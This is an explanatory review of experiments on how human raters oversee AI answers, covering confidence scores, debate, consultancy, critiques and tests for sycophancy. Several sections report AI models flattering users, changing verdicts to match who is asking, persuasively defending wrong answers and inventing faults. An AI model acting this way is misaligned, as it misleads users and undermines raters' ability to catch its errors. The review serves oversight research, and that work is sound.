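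Si, Goyal and colleagues had already found a similar pattern in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), which tested each display on 16 people. People who read ChatGPT's explanations checked claims faster than people who read retrieved passages, with similar accuracy, but they over-relied on wrong explanations. Explanations that argued both sides reduced over-reliance but did not clearly beat the passages. Showing an explanation with the passages was no better than showing the passages alone. The groups were small, but the DeepMind and Theta experiments later supported the same concern about adding an AI's argument to evidence.

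### How often the AI must be right

As with the commentary in the first section's invented example, whether a full report helps depends on the mix of cases. Let p be the share of cases in which the AI is right. If raters keep the accuracy rates from the DeepMind experiment, then

accuracy with evidence, reasoning and verdicts = 86% × p + 45% × (1 − p)

accuracy with evidence only = 79.3% × p + 64% × (1 − p)

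The first display works better than no assistance once the AI is right in about 53% of cases, but the AI must be right in about 74% for it to work better than evidence alone. On the 280 uncertain sentences, the AI was right in 60.5% of cases, which is why evidence alone worked better.

A third option is to accept the AI's verdict without asking a rater, which has an accuracy of p. This beats showing raters the full report once p passes about 76%. By this arithmetic, the full report is the best of the three options only when p is roughly 74% to 76%, and its advantage there is less than a percentage point. Below that range, showing raters the evidence alone is more accurate, and above it, accepting the AI's verdict is.

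These thresholds assume that raters would respond the same way to easier sentences, which may not be true. They also apply to one rater at a time, and several raters voting together would be more accurate. In the Theta experiment, adding an explanation to the sources starts to help when the AI is right in about 57% of cases. This threshold is lower than 74% mainly because everyone had already seen Theta's verdict, so the explanation could do less further harm. Each developer would need to measure the rates for its own task, but the calculation would be the same.

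### Using confidence to choose which cases people judge

A confidence score can also stay off the rater's screen and determine which cases reach her. Jain and colleagues accepted the AI's verdict when its score was above 62% and sent the other 280 sentences to people. The gain from this arrangement is

share of cases sent to people × (people's accuracy on them − the AI's accuracy on them)

About 14.6% of the sentences went to human raters. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, while the majority verdict of several unassisted raters was right on about 71%. Using the raters' verdicts for these sentences raised accuracy on the full set from 87.7% to 89.3%. In a later round, majority verdicts from raters with evidence were right on 84.5% of the same sentences, which raised accuracy on the full set to 91.3%.

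The researchers chose the 62% cutoff using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. This probably makes the result look slightly better than it would on new sentences, although a range of cutoffs worked.

The rise from 89.3% to 91.3% can't all be due to the evidence. The later wave was open to people who had taken part before, so many of its raters may have had more practice than the unassisted raters in the first wave. A third wave of experiments, with an average of 471 people per group, supports this explanation. Unassisted raters were right on 82.7% of all the sentences, up from 75.1% in the first wave. Their majority verdicts brought the combined system to 90.3%, and those of raters shown evidence brought it to 90.5%, a difference that could easily be chance.

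On the 280 uncertain sentences, the full report with confidence scores now reduced individual accuracy from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). The same report without scores was not clearly worse than no help. Raters who had become better at the task had less to gain from the AI's conclusions and could still be misled by them.

The raters may have improved through practice on this task and on similar ones for other teams, or the mix of people may have changed between waves. In either case, a developer can't test a display once and assume it will keep working. Some raters should continue to work without help, so the developer can see when the help stops being useful.

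### Showing the score to people

*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025) tested both uses of confidence with GPT-4o, which gave participants no reasoning or evidence. The researchers calibrated its scores against the correct answers. Participants judged statements drawn from Wikipedia, had a link to search for information, and were paid more for accurate judgments.

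In the first stage, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each with the AI's score on the screen. The researchers used the results to design policies for a second stage, in which each person judged statements under five arrangements.

| Who decided | What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| People, in every case | The overall share of true statements | 68.9% |
| People, in every case | The AI's score | 72.3% |
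| People, in every case | One of three broad score levels | 72.5% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise | The average score for the cases they received | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, people otherwise | The AI's score | 74.9% |

When people judged every case, showing them the AI's confidence score raised their accuracy by 3.5 points, but they still did slightly worse than the AI alone, which was right 73.3% of the time. Results were best when the AI decided the cases it was confident about and people judged the rest. Showing people the exact score on those remaining cases made almost no difference (p = 0.44). The scores were all near the middle, so they gave people little information.

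When the AI was confident, people followed it too little. They would have done better to adopt its verdict whenever the score was below 33% or above 69%. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that people trusted their own findings too much. In the first stage, 16% of the statements that participants called definitely true were false. People also put in less effort when the AI was confident, spending about 40% less time on a statement with a score of 100% than on one with a score of 50%.

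The two experiments used different displays and cases, which may explain why people relied too much on the AI at DeepMind and too little on it in the Wikipedia experiment. At DeepMind, people saw a report with arguments for its verdict, and the main comparison covered only sentences on which the AI was often wrong. In the Wikipedia experiment, people saw only a number, and they responded too little to it when the AI was usually right.

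The definition of over-reliance also matters. If a rater who is right 75% of the time alone starts always following an AI that is right 90% of the time, her overall accuracy rises by 15 points, but her accuracy on the cases where the AI is wrong falls from 75% to zero. By the usual definition that is complete over-reliance, although following the AI was a good decision on average. A developer who only wants the most accurate labels might accept this, but one who pays people to catch the AI's mistakes shouldn't, because the rater's grades no longer add anything to the AI's.

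### What a calibrated score leaves out

Suppose 100 answers about leases each have a score of 80%, and the score is perfectly calibrated, so 20 of the answers are wrong. A rater who trusts the score to that degree has well-calibrated trust, but the score gives her no reason to treat any of the answers differently. If she uses only the score, she will accept them all, including the wrong ones.

To tell the answers apart, she needs information that differs between them. If her own evidence is independent of whatever produced the score, she should combine the two like this:

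odds that the answer is right = score / (1 − score) × L

L is the probability of the rater's evidence if the answer is right, divided by its probability if the answer is wrong. A score of 80% gives odds of 4 to 1 that the answer is right. If she then finds a clause in the lease that is 20 times more likely to appear when the answer is wrong, L is 1/20 and the odds fall to 1 to 5, or about a 17% chance. Among answers with the same score, only L separates the right ones from the wrong ones, and she can learn L from the lease but not from the score.

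In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2020), Zhang, Liao and Bellamy found that confidence scores helped people trust the AI more when it was more likely to be right, but this alone didn't improve the joint decisions. Improving them also depends on whether the person knows something the AI doesn't.

Scores that vary can still separate right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5. An AI that is right 80% of the time and gives every answer a score of 80% is perfectly calibrated but gets only 0.5 on this measure. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026), the models' stated confidence got 0.73 for Anthropic's Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Rescaling the scores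 made them better calibrated overall, but didn't necessarily make them better at picking out errors.

Another weakness of a score from repeated sampling is that it measures consistency. If the tenant's stated belief leads a model to answer "one month" in all 50 runs, the score will be 100% and sycophancy will look like certainty. A developer could check for this by removing the tenant's belief from the question and sampling again, but a rater who sees only the score can't detect it.

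### Scores and confident wording

Calibrated scores have been checked by comparing earlier scores with correct answers, but a phrase such as "I'm certain" may not have been checked this way. People respond to both, as the confident closing sentences in the reasoning experiments showed.

Wording that reflects how likely a model is to be right can help people judge its answers. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues found in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025) that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers after reading the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers adjusted the wording to match the models' internal confidence, people became better at judging how accurate the answers were and at telling right answers from wrong ones.

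The wording of a hedge matters too. *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024) reports an experiment with 404 people in which first-person hedges made participants agree with the AI less often and answer more accurately. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that could have been due to chance. The benefit depends on hedges appearing mostly on doubtful answers. If a model hedged every answer equally, people would be more cautious but no better at finding the errors.

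When raters see a tested confidence score, the model's own expressions of certainty should be removed from the answer. Otherwise a rater may see a score of 60% beside a confidently worded answer, and nobody will know whether the score or the wording affected her grade.

### Harder tasks and other kinds of help

The gains at DeepMind came from cases where the AI's score was low and people were more accurate than the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) found few such cases in a wider set of tasks, including answering science questions, working with long documents and detecting deception. GPT-5-mini was right 68.9% of the time, compared with 49.9% for the majority verdict of human raters. Sending uncertain cases to people raised accuracy to only 69.3%, a gain too small for the study to distinguish from chance. On the deception tasks,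 the model's confidence was no better than guessing at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation, on the questions where it was least confident. This raised people's accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. Most of the gain came from questions the model had answered correctly, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On the others it rose by 5.3 points, which could be due to chance. Participants tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right.

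Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this in a larger study with 416 raters and 3,957 items, many of them about safety. They showed up to three candidate answers in random order and hid the model's confidence. In two of the datasets, when the model's top answer was wrong but another candidate was right, raters who picked from the list still chose the right one only 11% and 16% of the time. On all the items Sonnet got wrong, the majority verdict was right 20.6% of the time with this help and 36.7% without it. Accuracy dropped similarly on the items Gemini got wrong when raters used a second method, which split the task into smaller questions and filled in most of the answers.

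These comparisons are weaker evidence than the DeepMind experiment, because Shi and colleagues treat them as observational and don't claim that the help caused the drop. On some datasets, the comparison models could also search the web, while the models that produced the help couldn't. The pattern is still a concern for safety work, because raters judging detailed plans by AI agents correctly identified 89.7% of the unsafe plans without help, 81.2% with the candidate answers and 84.9% with the smaller questions.

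On 12.7% of the items, people working without help were right and Sonnet was wrong, so always choosing the correct answer when they differed would have raised accuracy from Sonnet's 65.3% to 78.0%. None of the scores came close to identifying those items reliably. Across 260 combinations of datasets, scores and raters, using a score to choose between the person and the AI on each item was on average 0.3 points less accurate than using whichever was better overall.

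Neither study tested an evidence-only display, though Shi and colleagues recommend it as a starting point. Such a display would need a different form for these tasks, because a web search can't show whether an agent's plan is unsafe or whether a model is lying. For an agent, raters might see the commands it ran and the files it changed in place of quotations, without its explanation of why it did so.

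## Oversight experiments with critiques, debates and two-sided arguments

In the fact-checking experiments, raters could often find the truth with a web search. They will have a harder time with outputs they can't check alone, such as a long proof or an AI agent's plan. Researchers study this problem by asking people to judge answers from a system that knows more than they do, and varying what else appears on the screen.

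### Judging a system that knows more

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes a design called sandwiching. Researchers choose a task that a model does better than ordinary participants but worse than experts. The participants try to find the right answers with the model's help, and the researchers judge how well they did by comparing their answers with the experts'.

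These experiments use several displays. The last column applies them to the tenant's question from the first section.

| Display | What the rater sees | On the lease question |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | One AI arguing for an answer the researchers assigned, which is wrong half the time | A case for one month or for two, chosen at random |
| Open consultancy | One AI arguing for the answer it selected itself | A case for one month, if that is the model's answer |
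| Double consultancy | Separate arguments for two answers | A case for each, with no replies |
| Debate | Two AIs arguing for different answers and replying to each other | A case for each, with replies |
| Critique | An answer and an AI's objections to it | "One month", with the objection that clause 11 applies |

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that people can't check directly. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's errors, so the rater doesn't have to find them alone. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues explain in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) that the method depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie.

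### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman's experiment used a simpler method: people chatted with a model and then answered questions. One group got multiple-choice questions from practice exams. The other got questions about a story of roughly 5,000 words and had five minutes for each question, which is too little time to read the story.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
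|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model alone, with the best prompting | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined by weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |

In Bowman and colleagues' experiments, people working with the model scored higher than the model alone and higher than they did unaided. But the results come from only four people per task. The researchers had hired five for each and excluded the best one, who outscored the model without help. They also showed participants the right answer after every question, which raters in real oversight wouldn't see.

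In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations. On the exam questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they answered correctly and 5.6 when they answered incorrectly. A second dataset from the same team showed a larger gap, 3.6 against 5.8. If careful questioning of the model had produced the gains, longer conversations should have led to better answers. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

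A rough calculation shows that this strategy could account for the exam result. Each question had four options, so people who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 57%, as they did alone. If they copied the model instead of guessing, and it was right on 57% of those questions too, they would score

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.57 = about 75%

The actual score was 75.4%. This doesn't prove that people worked that way, and the message counts have another explanation, since hard questions produce both longer conversations and more mistakes. On the story questions, the same calculation gives 72%, below the actual 76.8%, and the number of messages was unrelated to accuracy. People could check the model's answers to those questions by asking for a quotation and finding it in the text.

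The benefit of deferring in this way shrinks as models learn more of what people know.

### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment on subjects that participants knew little about. They recruited 192 people and gave each of them four two-choice questions on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Everyone knew that the model, an older one from OpenAI, was usually right. Its original answers were right on three of each person's four questions.

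Participants first gave their own answer and then questioned the model, without access to the web. Before the conversation, half of them also read two arguments written by the model, one for each answer. The arguments didn't reply to each other, so this display was closer to double consultancy than to debate.

People were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% after it, but they would have scored 75% by adopting the model's original answers. Those who read both arguments scored 73% and those who did not scored 69%, a difference that could be due to chance.

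When the model's original answer was wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001). The paper shows the size of this gain only in a chart, but it can be estimated from the overall scores. The model was wrong on a quarter of the questions, so a 4-point gain overall would mean a gain of about 16 points on those questions if accuracy on the rest stayed the same. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, so it is weaker evidence than their main tests.

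Even with this gain, people missed most of the model's errors. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had originally got wrong, and 72 of them (38%) answered it correctly. In 20 of these cases, the model switched to supporting the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, participants noticed contradictions in its responses or worked out the answer from them. A model whose errors were consistent with each other would give people fewer contradictions to find.

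### Research after seeing the model's answer

The second study gave people more time and let them check the model's answers. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in Britain to answer 48 questions each, on subjects similar to those in the first study. Participants estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, read GPT-4's answer and explanation, and estimated the probabilities again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving their final probabilities. As in the first study, they knew that the model was usually right. It answered 75% of the questions correctly.

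Half of the participants also saw a list of things to look up, which GPT-4 had written to help them test its answer. For a Lojban translation, for example, it suggested checking the exact meaning of two verbs. The lists didn't improve accuracy, which was 73% with them and 74% without. One reason may be the quality of the suggestions, since experts thought only about 40% of them would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

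After their research, people in both groups were on average more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers, so the research helped them somewhat to tell right answers from wrong ones. Confidence in wrong answers still rose in a later wave of 39 people who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who reads that the tenant owes one month's notice might open the lease, find clause 4 and feel reassured. She would have confirmed a true statement in the model's answer without testing the answer's conclusion.

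The study doesn't show how much of the effect came from seeing the answer first, because everyone in the two main groups saw it before they began their research. Some wrong answers may also have looked right to anyone who searched for them. Ten other people researched the questions with no AI help and scored 73%, about the same as the main groups. Two of them, at 90% and 88%, beat all 106 participants who had seen the model's answer, while another two scored 50% and 58%. The researchers recruited this group separately rather than at random from the same pool, so the comparison is only suggestive. A better test would randomly assign people to see the model's answer either before or after their research.

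Until someone runs that test, it makes sense to have raters record their own view, or at least gather the relevant facts, before they see the answer. One of Bowman's participants asked the model about individual facts before asking the whole question and wrote that this "helped me not get primed into believing false answers". Raters can do this for questions like the tenant's, but not when the answer itself is what they have to grade, as with an essay.

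### When debate helps

Early experiments with human debaters produced opposite results, and they differed mainly in how much of the source the raters could see. All of them used hard questions about short stories, each with one right and one wrong answer to choose from.

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) gave 194 online workers 90 seconds with the full story. Some also saw short excerpts that writers had picked to support each answer, and others saw both the excerpts and the writers' arguments. Workers did best with the excerpts but no arguments. About a quarter of those surveyed said they mistrusted the arguments.

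The arguments in that experiment didn't respond to each other, so Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) added rebuttals in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They selected the better half of 32 raters and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. These raters were right 74.8% of the time with excerpts alone and 72.2% with the arguments and rebuttals added, which wasn't a significant difference.

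Michael and colleagues let the debaters, but not the raters, read the story. Debaters could show the raters short quotations, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team. Raters were right in 84% of debates, compared with 74% of sessions with a single human consultant (p = 0.04). The researchers added the consultant sessions partway through the project, so the two conditions involved different mixes of people and questions. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate had no advantage.

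Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) got a better result with AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For each turn, their system generated 16 arguments and used the one that another model rated most persuasive. The 21 human raters had all passed a training stage.

| Experiment | What raters could read | Without debate | With debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish, with rebuttals | The story for five minutes, and excerpts | 74.8% (excerpts alone) | 72.2% |
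| Michael, human experts | Verified quotations only | 74% (consultancy) | 84% |
| Michael, GPT-4 | Verified quotations only | 80% (consultancy) | 78% |
| Khan, AI experts | Verified quotations only | 78% (consultancy) | 88% |

In Khan's experiment, raters who saw only the question and the two answers were 60% accurate. Letting raters question the debaters did not change their accuracy.

When raters can't see the story, an opponent can supply evidence they have no other way to get. In 52% of the mistakes with human consultants, the consultant was arguing for the wrong answer and the rater failed to get the key evidence from them. In a debate about the lease, the other side would quote clause 11. Arguments add less when raters already have the text and well-chosen excerpts, as in Parrish's experiments.

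Khan's tests with judge models support this explanation. The models were most accurate when they saw only the experts' quotations, less accurate with quotations and arguments, and least accurate with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues point out that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer is correct. The DeepMind experiment had a similar result, in that evidence helped more without the AI's reasoning and verdict.

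*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also reviews earlier experiments in which debate had a smaller advantage over consultancy on mathematics, coding and logic than on tasks with hidden passages. The judges were AIs, but the pattern fits the human results.

### Persuasive experts and weak baselines

Khan's team also found that more persuasive consultants made judge models less accurate, while more persuasive debaters made them more accurate. A skilled consultant can defend a wrong answer unopposed, but a debater faces an equally skilled opponent. If this holds for people, debate should be harder to manipulate than a single explanation. However, the debaters came from models already trained to be honest, and may have been worse at defending wrong answers than a deceptive model would be.

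The comparison with consultancy can also make debate look more useful than it is. The consultant is set up to be wrong half the time, so someone who trusts it completely scores 50%. Real models are usually right much more often. Michael and colleagues defend consultancy as a worst case, a stand-in for a model that RLHF has taught to sound right whether or not it is. The equal split also gives raters the same starting odds in both displays. But a developer deciding what to put on a grading screen needs to know whether debate beats the model's ordinary answer and explanation, a setup called open consultancy.

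In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025), 68 people judged claims about COVID-19 in 896 sessions. Half of the participants held mainstream views and half were sceptics. In debate sessions, two copies of GPT-4o debated the claim. In consultancy sessions, one copy argued for an assigned side. Both formats cited sources. The participants' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

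From the published breakdown, people were right about 84% of the time when the consultant was right and 37% when it was wrong. If the consultant is right in a share p of cases, then

accuracy with consultancy = 84% × p + 37% × (1 − p)

This passes debate's 70.1% when p reaches about 70%. With a consultant that was right 75% of the time, like the models in Recchia's studies, people would score about 72%. They would score 75% if they accepted everything it said. The estimate assumes people would respond to its arguments in the same way, although they would probably trust a consultant more if they knew it was usually right. Debate could still be worth using to catch the model's errors, but on these figures it wouldn't give the most accurate labels.

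Consultancy can also be too easy for the rater. Michael's participants were right 87% of the time when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer and 74% of the time when it argued for the right one, apparently because GPT-4 was bad at lying. A model trained to defend its answers persuasively would be a harder test. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment with human judges and a modern frontier model in which an oversight method had beaten open consultancy.

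Part of debate's advantage may come simply from showing the judge both sides. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), AI judges were right on 56.7% of hard questions with one consultant, 62.0% with two consultants who argued opposite sides without replying to each other (double consultancy), and 65.7% with debate. More than half of the gain came from adding the second argument. On easier questions the figures were 73.5%, 82.2% and 82.5%, so the replies added almost nothing.

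### A larger test with newer models

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested 507 people with arguments from Claude Opus 4.5. The questions covered ten unfamiliar scientific and technical subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. The researchers arranged the groups so that about half the people started with a false general belief about their subject. Each person judged one question before and after reading a debate or talking to a consultant. The debaters had no hidden text to quote from.

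Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate (p = 0.028) and fell from 51.3% to 48.8% with consultancy. The debate group started below 50%, the score expected from guessing, so its accuracy would have risen to about 50% even if the debate had only made people unsure and they had then guessed. The published percentages imply that this group had about 92 people, which puts the margin of error on its final score at about 10 points. This group's final score alone can't show that people did better than guessing.

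Another group read debates before discussing them, and its results strengthen the case. Across the two groups, 61.3% of people's judgments after the debate were right, which is harder to explain by guessing. Among people who were at least 75% confident, 74.0% were right. Their confidence was therefore informative, whereas Fernandes's participants were almost as sure of their wrong answers as of their right ones.

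Carro and colleagues also compared ways to combine several people's judgments. A majority vote after the debate was right 62.5% of the time, and a vote weighted by confidence was right 65.3% of the time. Group discussion barely changed accuracy, which was 63.0% before and 62.2% after. A developer with several raters per item can therefore collect separate judgments and skip the discussion.

AI judges benefited less consistently. With no beliefs assigned in advance, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4% after reading debates, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A debate format that works for people therefore needs separate testing with a judge model before that model replaces human judges.

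### Critiques that find faults and invent them

A critique is easier for a rater to use than a debate because it points to a particular fault. Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI tested critiques in *Self-Critiquing Models for Assisting Human Evaluators* (2022). People who saw a model's critiques of a summary found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including some that the researchers had asked writers to plant.

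*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024), also from OpenAI, describes CriticGPT, a model trained to review computer code. CriticGPT caught more bugs than paid human reviewers did, but it also reported bugs that didn't exist. People working with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones, so the human reviewers helped mainly by rejecting bad objections.

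False objections matter most when the answers are usually right. Suppose 20 of 100 answers are wrong, and a critic objects to 80% of the wrong answers and 30% of the right ones. The critic will make 16 justified objections and 24 mistaken ones. A rater who accepts every objection will reject more good answers than bad ones, so the critique helps only if she can check it. Code reviewers can often run the program, and a tenant can read the relevant clause of the lease, but someone judging Lojban grammar without a reference book has no similar way to check.

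Developers can also adjust how often a critic objects. A critic that objects more often catches more bugs but also raises more false alarms, so the number of bugs it catches is not very informative unless the false alarms are counted too.

### Better judgment or more doubt

Two-sided displays, like a critic that objects to everything, could make people doubt every answer instead of helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

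In Recchia's first study, reading both arguments seems to have made people more doubtful in general. Those who read both moved less toward the model's answer, and the researchers found no clear sign that this depended on whether the answer was right. General doubt can still improve accuracy. Suppose a rater is 80% sure of the model's right answers and 55% sure of its wrong ones. If both figures drop by ten points, she still accepts the right answers but now rejects the wrong ones, although she is no better at telling them apart. However, the group that read both arguments gave less accurate probabilities, so a developer who uses raters' confidence as well as their verdicts would lose information.

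Parrish's second experiment let raters decline to answer, under rules that gave them either a weak or a strong reason to do so when unsure. The table shows their final judgments under both sets of rules.

| Reason to decline | Display | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Excerpts | 74.8% | 17.5% | 7.7% |
| Weak | Excerpts and arguments | 72.2% | 20.7% | 7.1% |
| Strong | Excerpts | 66.7% | 13.7% | 19.6% |
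| Strong | Excerpts and arguments | 64.7% | 13.3% | 22.0% |

Changing the rules affected how often raters declined much more than adding arguments did. A developer who wants raters to be more cautious can therefore reward caution directly, without asking raters to read a debate.

Doubt can't explain the best debate results, though. People who guess between two answers score 50% on average. Khan's raters scored 88%, and Rahman's improved from an initial 63.2%, whereas more guessing would have lowered their score. Rahman's participants with mainstream views switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 8.6% of debate sessions, compared with 22.9% of consultancy sessions, where they heard only one side.

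Palod and colleagues, Si and colleagues, and researchers at DeepMind tested simpler two-sided displays, with mixed results. Debate has worked best when each side could reveal verified evidence that the rater couldn't otherwise see. It's unclear whether raters need the arguments as well as the evidence. Researchers could test this by repeating the hidden-story experiments and showing some raters only the quotations each debater chose.

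## Studies of whether people notice sycophancy

A rater with the lease can see that "one month" is wrong, but not whether the model output it because the tenant expected it. To find out, she would need to see the model's answer to someone who expects two months.

### Why a single answer seldom reveals it

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, mention several behaviours that the term covers, including agreeing with a user's false claim, praising excessively and withholding correction. They warn that results are hard to compare when researchers mean different things by the term. Raters can see excessive praise, but agreement is harder to judge because the user may be right. Agreement is sycophantic only if the answer would have changed had the user held another view, and raters normally see only one version of the exchange.

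The problem is worse for personal advice, which often has no reference answer. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term social sycophancy for excessive approval of a user's actions, perspective and self-image. A model can do this even while contradicting the user. For example, it might tell someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" that they didn't, which may be what they hoped to hear.

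Suppose the tenant's landlord texts at noon to say that she will bring possible new tenants to see the flat at two. The tenant is working at home and turns them away. The lease doesn't mention viewings. That evening, the tenant and the landlord each describe the quarrel to the same chatbot, giving the same facts. The chatbot tells the tenant that two hours' notice was too short and he was right to refuse, but it tells the landlord that two hours was enough and he should have let them in.

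Either reply looks reasonable alone. Together they contradict each other, so at least one of them depended on who was asking. Because a model's replies vary from run to run, a developer should ask several times and calculate

effect of the user's side = share of replies favouring the tenant when he asks − share favouring him when the landlord asks

If those shares are 90% and 20%, the effect is 70 points. If the model favours the tenant 90% of the time no matter who asks, the effect is zero, even though the tenant still usually hears what he wants.

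Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *ELEPHANT*, built a test of this kind from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. It pairs each of 1,591 original posts with a retelling from the other party's point of view. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, ran the test on GPT-5.4-mini. The model cleared both parties in 24.6% of pairs with no special instructions, 19.4% when told to put accuracy ahead of agreement, and 62.7% when told to put agreement first. Not every such pair is a failure, because the test allows only two verdicts, and a model that blames neither party has to clear both.

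These rates also suggest how much a rater could learn from one pair. Suppose she knows she is grading either the accuracy-first or the agreement-first version, with even odds. If the model clears both parties, the odds that it is the agreement-first version rise to 62.7 / 19.4, or about 3.2 to 1, a 76% chance. Three independent pairs with the same result would raise the chance to about 97%. One pair is therefore useful evidence, but a rater would need several before drawing a firm conclusion about a model.

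### What a rater would need to see

For the quarrel, the rater needs both accounts and both replies. For other questions, it may be enough to show the model's answer without the user's view. Naveed and Fain asked GPT-5.4-mini for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems, with and without a remark from the user. Excluding ties, the feedback was more positive in 94.7% of comparisons when the user said they really liked the work, and in only 2.2% when the user said they really disliked it. A rater who saw only the positive feedback on a poem could not tell that the user's remark had produced it.

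This differs from an ordinary pairwise comparison, in which both answers respond to the same message and may both flatter the same person. The rater also needs a different question, because asking which reply is better makes little sense when the replies are for different people. The rater could instead be asked whether the model applied the same standard to both.

A paired display has weaknesses. The tenant may express his view throughout his account, so that no neutral version exists. Rewriting the account can also change relevant facts, and the model may then be right to answer differently. A model that overpraises everyone will look consistent, so raters still need a separate question about unearned praise and missing criticism.

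Nobody seems to have tested this display on raters. The closest evidence comes from *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), which describes Reddit users who tested ChatGPT by pretending to be a second person, submitting deliberately flawed proposals or comparing its reply with another model's. People who post about sycophancy have usually noticed it already, so their posts can't show how many others miss it. An experiment could randomly assign raters to see one reply or a pair, using some models that change sides and some that don't, and count how often raters catch sycophancy and how often they raise false alarms.

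Without the second version, a rater has to guess. The questionnaire in Yu and Rau's *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) asks people to guess whether the assistant "would have agreed with me even if my actions were clearly in the wrong". Written guidelines may help somewhat. In a pilot for *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026), three annotators used a rubric to classify 48 interactions and agreed on 86.1% of paired judgments. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.67, but only 0.46 for whether the user had given the model a cue to follow. Two of the annotators had helped write the paper, so raters new to the rubric might agree less.

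Until recently, researchers rarely asked people whether they noticed sycophancy. *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the main ways of measuring sycophancy and found that none checked how people perceive it. Most studies that do are from 2026.

### What people approve

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five AI assistants tested. The assistants abandoned correct answers when users challenged them and gave kinder feedback on work that users said they had written. Both people and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one.

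Cheng and colleagues extended the question to personal disputes, in three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong, but weren't told about that judgment. They then read a reply that either approved or disapproved of the person's actions. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their actions. The table shows the effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on seven-point scales.

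| | Imagined dispute (804 people) | Imagined dispute, second experiment (801) | Own dispute (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People gave higher grades to the replies that made them less willing to apologise. They also trusted the approving model more and were more inclined to use it again. They often described it as "objective", "fair" or "honest". A warm or neutral tone made no significant difference to how right people felt, so removing friendly phrases from a reply before grading probably wouldn't remove the effect of its verdict.

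Cheng and colleagues compared approving replies with disapproving ones and left out a neutral condition because people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The higher grades may therefore reflect dislike of criticism as much as enjoyment of agreement. In either case, a reward model trained on such grades would favour taking the user's side.

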